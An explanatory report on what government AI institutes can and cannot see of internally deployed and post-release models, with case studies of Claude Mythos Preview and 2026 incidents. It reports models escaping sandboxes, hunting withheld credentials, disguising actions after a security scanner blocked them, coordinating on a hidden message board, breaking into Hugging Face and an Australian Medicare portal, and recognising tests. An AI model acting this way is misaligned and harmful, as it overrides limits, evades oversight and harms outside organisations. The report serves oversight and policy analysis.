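# Government blind spots over internally deployed and post-release AI systems

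## What government AI institutes can see and what they cannot

A government AI institute is a state technical body that tests advanced AI models. The two main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a smaller American centre inside the Department of Commerce. The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Neither institute is a regulator, and neither can order a company to hand over a model or forbid its release.

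Both work mainly by testing a model shortly before the developer releases it outside the company. The developer gives testers access for some days or weeks, and they measure what the model can do in fields such as hacking and biological weapons, then report their findings to the developer. This gives a government a fairly good picture of one version of the model at one time. But companies can use a model internally long before the test, users and developers can make it more capable afterwards, and some developers publish the model itself for anyone to copy.

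### How a pre-release test works

A model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Many companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Their safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking the people who open accounts.

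Testers want the safeguards off for part of the work. If a model refuses to help break into a network, the tester learns about its refusal training but not whether it could have done the job. Testers leave the safeguards on to find out how hard a criminal would have to work to get around them. In May 2026 CAISI said that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Its agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

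A typical test task has a result that testers can check, such as a question with a known answer or a simulated network to break into. This works less well for agents, which are models that carry out long series of steps on a computer without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gave the example of an agent booking a flight in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so a tester could miss a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Governments can therefore miss unsafe behavior even on the one occasion when they test a model.

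### The American arrangement

No law obliges a company to give either institute a model. In the United States, the centre gets access through agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements cover evaluation before release and assessment after it. CAISI said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that "remain unreleased".

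A government body had examined models that the public had never used, so internal models are not inherently invisible to government. How much this matters is harder to judge. In its announcement, CAISI did not break down the 40 evaluations by developer, separate those done before release from those done after, or say whether the unreleased models were already in use inside their developers or only awaiting release. Later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July.

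President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He told several departments to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and he put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". He also told the departments to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still under development is covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

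That offer is narrow. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gives access for two days has met the order's description. The period is counted back from release to outsiders, and use inside the company does not trigger any period of access. The benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, so it would not measure skill in biology, for example. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The text does not mention the testing centre, although the drafters had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the centre.

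The finished framework might go further than the order, but outsiders could not check. A White House official confirmed in early August that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen any details either before the White House briefed companies the next day. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it.

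In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for funding, check the assessments. There is a decent case for keeping a benchmark of hacking skills classified, since a public one could help attackers choose their tools, but that reasoning does not obviously apply to the framework's rules.

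### The condition of the two institutes

While this second channel was developing, the centre lost much of its standing. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, according to Transformer, the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and was no longer publishing its research.

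The new name fits an order Trump signed in September, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Executive Gov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). A change in who directs the staff probably matters more. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the centre's findings will favour the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

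It could use the money, because its budget is much smaller than UK AISI's. The Associated Press reported a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer gave about $15 million for 2026, because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan, and called the British funding almost six times larger. Both accounts put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

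UK AISI also has more than three times the staff of the American centre, and the difference shows in what developers publish. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI issued with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. American findings may be classified, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the work. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, and its influence comes from good connections. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

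### One model from training to copying

A company training a model knows nearly everything about it, including the data, the amount of computation and the scores of each intermediate version. If the company rents its chips, the owner of the data centre knows how many the job occupied. A government institute knows only what the company has chosen to tell it, and the company may have told it nothing.

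In February the company's engineers start using the model in their own work. This is called internal deployment, whether or not outsiders can also use the model. The model writes code, runs experiments and perhaps helps to build its successor. It may have weaker safeguards than customers will get, and access to systems that customers will never be able to use. If it does something alarming, the evidence is inside the company, in the logs of what the model did and in the engineers' memories.

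CAISI described its agreements as a way to share information about capabilities, and its announcement did not mention records of what a model has done in use. A tester can learn from a capability score that a model is able to break into a server, but would need the model's activity logs to know whether and when it tried to. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some reporting on internal use, but the testing institutes work outside those laws.

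In April, three weeks before launch, the company gives the institutes access. For the first time, people in government have first-hand results. But the company chose the date, the version and the length of the testing period, and it may keep adjusting the model after the testers finish.

The model launches in May, and many people then learn a little about it. The company sees accounts and requests, customers see how the model performs on their own problems, and anyone, including government officials, can read the company's published report on its own tests. Officials can also buy access like anybody else, with the safeguards on.

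Over the summer the model becomes more capable, partly without any change to its weights. Some of the improvement comes from better scaffolding (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A bare model can only produce text, but with scaffolding it can run a command, read the error message and try something else. The model also gets more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Suppose it solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%; over 100 attempts it is above 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, and the user needs some way to recognise a success. Success is easy to recognise in hacking, because attackers can tell whether they have got into the server.

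Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. A finished model is trained further on a smaller set of data, which costs far less than the original training. The developer may do this to improve the product, and a customer may do it to specialize the model for a particular task. Knowledge of these gains is scattered among the developer, customers who may prefer to keep a good harness to themselves, and researchers who publish what they find. The institutes have their test results from April. The American agreements provide for assessment after release, so testers may return, but someone has to decide that a new harness or a bigger computing budget justifies another assessment.

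In December the company publishes the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can now download the file, run it on private machines, fine-tune it to remove the refusals, and share the result. The company's filters and account checks don't apply to these copies because they run on its own servers. Theft of the weights could have had much the same effect earlier. The website that hosts the file can count downloads, but neither it nor the company can see what happens to the copies afterward, because a copy on someone else's computer doesn't send logs back. If testers find something dangerous in January, the company can take the file off the website, but existing copies will still work.

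### Three blind spots, and what kind of ignorance they are

Between February and April, the hypothetical model did real work for weeks before any government institute tested it. This is a blind spot because one company holds all the information about the internal model, even though that information is probably in good order.

The blind spot over post-release gains is different because no company could provide complete information about them, even if it wanted to. The April results describe a particular combination of weights, tools and computing budget, and by September serious users may have switched to a different one.

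The position with open-weight models is nearly the reverse of that with internal models. A government can examine the published weights without anyone's permission, for as long as it likes and with the safeguards removed. But it cannot see how many copies exist, who has altered them or what they are doing.

Complaints about weak government oversight of AI often conflate an institute's lack of information, its lack of power to demand that information, and its lack of people to use it. Most of the American centre's problems in its bad year came from the lack of people, and money and a permanent director would do much to fix them. UK AISI has the money and staff but still depends on what developers agree to show it. Ten times the budget would let the American centre more thoroughly test the models that companies bring to it, but would not help it learn of a model that a company had decided to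 keep to itself.

More funding would help somewhat with released models, because anyone can buy access to one and test it again with better tools. A richer institute would therefore see more of the capability gains after release, but it would still be guessing which tools the people it worries about are using. Staffing is a real but largely separate problem, and the blind spots would remain even if it were solved.

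The bills that Transformer described in July deal mostly with staffing and permanence. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million, in effect letting it continue its present work more securely. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and require the largest developers to have a licensed outside auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. This requirement would compel developers to give an outsider access. The draft's sponsors had not introduced it by July, and its chances in that Congress were poor.

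In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested the technology only days before it went offline, and its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. An administration can evidently act quickly and forcefully against a model it knows about, but export controls give it no routine way to learn about the next one while the developer is still using it internally.

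Information and power also depend on each other. An official with legal authority to demand records must know that there is something to ask for, and an official who hears a rumour about an internal model but lacks that authority can only request information. A law could provide both for internal models, because an identifiable company holds the logs. It is unclear whether any law could do so for open-weight copies, because the government does not know who most of the people with the information are.

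## Claude Mythos Preview: a model used inside its developer before release

Claude Mythos Preview is a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and decided not to sell to the general public. Because it is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic offered it only to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's own staff had been using it for six weeks before the announcement. The company has since published a good deal about that period, including a list of things that went wrong, so the case gives a fair idea of how much outsiders can reconstruct when a developer is relatively open.

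### The dates

During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. It therefore held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published at launch, gives 24 February as the date the first early version went into internal use.

The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its publishing software and confirmed that "early access customers" were already trying the model.

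| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using an early version | 24 February | 0 |
| First outside customers get access | Not public; 26 March at the latest | At most 30 |
| Press reports the leak and Anthropic confirms it | 26 March | 30 |
| Government organisations test the model | Not public; 7 April at the latest | At most 42 |
| Anthropic announces the model | 7 April | 42 |

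The leak came 12 days before the announcement. Without it, the public would probably have waited the full 42 days to learn of the model. That is not especially long for the industry. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. But GPT-4 could do much less on its own than Mythos Preview, so a week of internal use matters more now.

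Anthropic has not published the date of the first government test, which is the important date for government oversight. In the system card, the company thanks unnamed "government organizations" for testing the model in areas including cyber, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons, but does not identify UK AISI as one of them. Officials may have had results before Anthropic's staff got the model, or they may have first seen it in April.

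Customers' early access to Mythos Preview has also led to a dispute over whether Anthropic followed its own safety policy. The policy requires the company to publish a discussion of risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. The most capable model in that report, published in February, was Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that launch partners had the model well before 7 April, when the discussion appeared. Nolan's report supports the claim about timing. The case against Anthropic also depends on whether a trial with selected customers counts as a "release", which is less clear. Either way, people who relied on the published risk report in March were reading about a weaker model than the one Anthropic's engineers were using.

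### What staff did with it

Anthropic gives few figures for the scale of internal use. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, says that staff use the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and other work. The system card reports clear cases of the model covering up its own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool. Finding even one case at that rate implies more than a million transcripts, though this is a rough guess that assumes they all came from this model.

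Stix and colleagues expected internal models to have weaker safeguards than the versions customers get. Safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, and a company has less reason to polish a model for its own employees than for paying customers. Developers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request; Anthropic used one when testing Mythos Preview for biological risks. Stix and colleagues acknowledged they were speculating because they had little evidence from inside companies.

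Mythos Preview was not tightly restricted for customers either, at least for hacking. Anthropic monitors their requests for signs of misuse but does not block them, because defenders need to do things that look like attacks. The larger difference between staff and customers was what the model could access. According to Anthropic's risk update, staff use it in research, model training, security and the design of safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. It cannot manage access permissions, but Anthropic concedes that it has the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the company considered, such as sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models.

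Customers who use the model on their own software give it none of those opportunities. An error in one customer's code mostly affects that customer, but an error in training data could pass into a successor that every customer later uses. A government institute testing that successor would have to notice the effect without knowing the cause.

Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal deployment, nearly all with early versions. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs, including those of other users. Another version published internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. Some versions searched a computer's memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and message the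 researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic believes the model was recklessly pursuing the tasks it had been given, with no hidden goal.

The 24-hour review caught none of the worst behaviour. A team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, such as replaying a week of real coding requests and pressing the model to steal its own weights. It found no coherent harmful goals and cleared the model for staff use. Anthropic later explained that the behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, which are hard to simulate, and that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work. The company admits it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the model. Government institutes that test models before release face the same difficulty. An institute with three weeks has more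 time than Anthropic's reviewers had, but it does not have the logs in which the company eventually found the problem.

Testers can examine some dangers of internal use in advance. Outside evaluators, whom Anthropic does not name, had two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview act as an AI research agent inside a company. They never saw either version sabotage safety research unprompted. When they placed the models midway through an act of sabotage, the earlier version continued in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The lack of unprompted sabotage is the weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well after recognising that it was being tested. In one experiment, it correctly distinguished real work from imitations 78% of the time when asked.

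### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively". They consider a model internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, which are tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operating infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. They call a model that only its developer can use an "unreleased model", and treat its risks as related but separate.

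Under the exclusive definition, the internal deployment of Mythos Preview began on 24 February and ended when the first outside customer got access, by 26 March at the latest. A reporting rule built on this definition would then stop applying to the model, even if the engineers' work stayed the same and the model kept writing training code with the same permissions. The definition also handles the incidents badly. Anthropic shared the troublesome early versions with some outside pilot users, so whether an incident counts as internal would depend on whether it happened before or after an unrelated customer got access.

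Stix and colleagues could avoid this problem because they define an AI system as more than its weights. Mythos Preview with access to Anthropic's internal tools could then count as a different system from the one customers use. That would keep the internal version inside the definition, but a regulator would have to track configurations, which companies change all the time.

Under the definition that Charnock and colleagues prefer, the internal deployment also began on 24 February, and it continues for as long as the model does privileged work. This definition fits the case much better, but it also covers almost any commercial model that a developer's engineers use for their own research, so regulators could end up reading a great many reports about ordinary coding assistants.

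Two later models show how the definitions of "unreleased" and "internally deployed" differ. The blogger thezvi describes them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, drawing on the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. The first is broadly similar to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, inside or outside the company. If hardly anyone uses it, it poses little danger of sabotaging research, but a thief would still want it. The second is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a later model in the series. It is for internal use only and presumably does privileged work, so it meets both definitions. Governments need to know about both models, which is a good reason to keep the two labels separate.

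### Why a developer keeps a model inside

Stix and colleagues saw two main incentives for keeping a model internal. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company may earn more by using a model that can do part of their work to speed up its own research than by offering it to customers. A company that expects the first developer of a very advanced system to take most of the market also has reason to keep the model, and any news of it, from competitors.

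The published reasons for holding back Mythos Preview were different. Anthropic said that the hacking skills that help defenders would also help attackers. Cost was another reason. The leaked drafts described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*, and Anthropic wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. An expensive model can still be worth running for a few thousand highly paid engineers, so high running costs could prolong internal use even if a company doesn't want to hide anything.

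### What Anthropic's own figures can tell an outsider

If models speed up research, they shorten the time before the next model arrives, and governments would want to know by how much. The best-known figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them. The geometric mean of the answers was about four. (A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so replies of two and eight average to four.)

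Staff were comparing Mythos Preview with having no AI help. They already had Opus 4.6, so unless that model was useless to them, they must have gained less from switching to Mythos Preview than the headline suggests. Their answers varied widely and were only impressions, and people are not always good judges of their own speed.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a fourfold speed-up in progress. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale, and faster programming doesn't remove that limit. Anthropic estimates that the overall pace of progress rose by less than a factor of two, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a gain of 40 would double it, then the power is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then make progress 4^0.19,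 or about 1.3, times as fast. This last figure is a rough calculation based on an assumed formula, not Anthropic's own estimate.

Other evidence in the system card is mixed. Anthropic combined many benchmark scores into one index and found that its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster than before, depending on where it split the trend. It attributes the acceleration to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, and admits that this is the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. It also followed up several early claims that the model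 had made a major research contribution, and found that each contribution was smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought.

All of these figures come from Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders find it hard to confirm what a developer reports without access to its internal models and the systems around them. A government could reasonably treat the survey and the steeper trend as grounds for asking to see the underlying records, but not as a substitute for them.

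### Washington first: the case of Mythos 5.1

UK AISI had closer ties to Anthropic than most outsiders did. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic later gave Mythos 5.1, a later model in the series, to comparable American organisations but did not give it to UK AISI before launch. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from UK AISI before release, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. TNW had not independently verified the report.

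*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the early access foreseen in the June executive order as exclusive to the US government. Ten days after the order, the US government issued the directive that took Anthropic's models offline. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended access for all customers to avoid breaching it. After that, a developer might well hesitate to send an unreleased model to a foreign government.

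Nobody has shown that this is what happened. Anthropic gave no reason, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported no confirmed one. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies and saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others. Neither side disclosed whether British testers would get the model later. Anthropic did give the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

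The better-staffed of the two main institutes therefore lost its chance to examine a major model through no fault of its own, and it had no legal way to object. An arrangement that depends on goodwill can end without either party announcing it.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for keeping quiet about internal models. Disclosing a large training run, or how a company divides its computing power between customers and research, reveals the company's plans to competitors and may provoke them to race. Descriptions of internal monitoring could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade it. Anthropic cut passages from its public risk update to reduce the risk of misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, but gave its technical staff and some outside reviewers access to the full text.

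Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can publish a summary, delay the sensitive parts, and still send the details to regulators or trusted assessors through the secure channels that auditors already use in other industries. This answers the worry about competition fairly well, but it answers the worry about theft less well, because every additional office that holds a description of a company's defences is another place to steal it from. They also concede that regulators may dislike what they find, and that pressure to disclose could make a company less keen to look for its own faults.

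The March leak weakens the case for secrecy a little further. Anthropic's staff uploaded the drafts to a system that made files public by default, and the company learned of the mistake from a journalist. Telling a government institute in February that the model existed would have added only a small risk of exposure by comparison. It is also hard to see a security reason to keep secret the dates still missing from the record, because a thief gains nothing from learning, months later, which day a government began its tests.

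## Unreleased models that broke into outside systems in 2026, and when governments learned of it

The early versions of Mythos Preview caused trouble mostly inside Anthropic. During 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still training or testing also broke into other organisations' computers, including those of an Australian government agency. Google and Meta also had cases. OpenAI and Anthropic took between nine days and several months to notice the break-ins they have dated, and governments generally learned of them even later.

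### A long-running model at OpenAI

In spring 2026, OpenAI let some staff use an unreleased model that could work on one problem for hours or days without help. In May it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, described the model's unwanted behavior.

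Earlier models usually gave up and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public benchmark for training small language models, with instructions to post its results only in the company's internal chat. Under the benchmark's rules, results were supposed to go on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them there. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method, and several later record-breaking entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and explained this openly in its comments to the user.

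OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each step separately. When it replayed some of the old sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated the cases they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the "several weeks" since, but gave no dates for the incidents, the pause or the restored access.

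On the day this fairly reassuring account appeared, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked another company during an evaluation. OpenAI (2026) explained the next day that it had left the new safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. Its improved monitoring covered models that staff were using, but not the models under test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and datasets, to look for answers to a hacking test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

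The behaviour began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report, one agent needed files it could not reach for its task, so it tried to get online on 8 May but failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the notes and began replying, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around then.

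On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. After a second alert the next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the following day the agents had internet access and a new message board. Different people at OpenAI had come across the old board in May and June, but OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know it existed.

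Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The test had 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Some agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score.

They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July the company disclosed an attack involving more than 17,000 automated actions, and wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting, as KQED reported.

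The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert went off at OpenAI because agents had also been attacking its internal network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them in response to its own break-in, a detail Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

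The earliest sign that the US government knew of the incident is from 23 July, when a White House official told Rozen of Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on it. It is unclear whether the briefing came before or after OpenAI's announcement.

### What the August reports added

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Most outsiders had known only about incidents over a few days in July, and they learned from the report about the message board in May and the alerts in June and July. The company conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

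METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research says the period in scope began on 26 June. Neither period includes the first messages in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

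Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had asked OpenAI for its logs, complained about those limits in a letter on 2 September. He noted that none of the agents had alerted a human. OpenAI had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, and had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring was disconnected during earlier tests. Casar had asked whether the company had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency, and OpenAI named none in its reply. Kratsios's briefing shows that some information reached the White House, but nobody has published a date for any formal notice.

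### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the best record on the government side, because a senator's request led to the release of almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order. An internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). The agent retrieved aggregate statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

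OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public. This was 84 days after the breach by the dates usually given, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time.

The message then went unread for about 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. They rated the incident "low" in impact. On 19 September an employee in the responsible minister's office asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute. Nobody had, and the employee suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute and the prime minister's office learned of the incident that day. The public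 found out on 24 September.

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

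### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of 141,006 evaluation runs found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, affecting three organisations in total. The models were told to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were also told that they could not reach the internet, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company supplying the test environment.

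Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that this might be the real internet, but convinced itself that it wasn't. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but accepts that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

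The earliest of these events happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The account does not mention notifying any government.

Much less is public about the incidents at Google and Meta. In September, Google confirmed a May incident involving its Gemini model. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* puts Meta's disclosure within days of OpenAI's.

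The table also lists two other OpenAI cases. In one, agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report but would not say when it received it, according to Fortune (2026). In the other, agents obtained data from US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

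| Incident (all dates 2026) | Event | Discovery by developer | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown; White House adviser briefed by 23 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
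| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September | By 7 September |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 25 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Gemini (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Within days of 21 July |

Only the Medicare case has a known date for all four steps, partly because the victim happened to be a government agency and a senator asked for its papers. The date of notice to a government is missing most often. Some notices may have been confidential, so an unknown date does not mean that the developer told nobody.

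### Models that nobody had deployed

The research model behind the Hugging Face attack began misbehaving during its training runs. The definition of internal deployment that Charnock and colleagues prefer doesn't cover an agent taking a hacking test, because the agent isn't doing privileged work for its developer. The definition from Stix and colleagues fits a little better, because a few OpenAI staff also used the model for research. But the first note on the message board dates from training, before anyone was using the model for work.

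The agent that entered the Medicare portal and Anthropic's models were also under evaluation. Customers could use the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies in the attack ran inside a test with reduced safeguards. A regulator would therefore have learned little from the product's release about the risk those copies posed.

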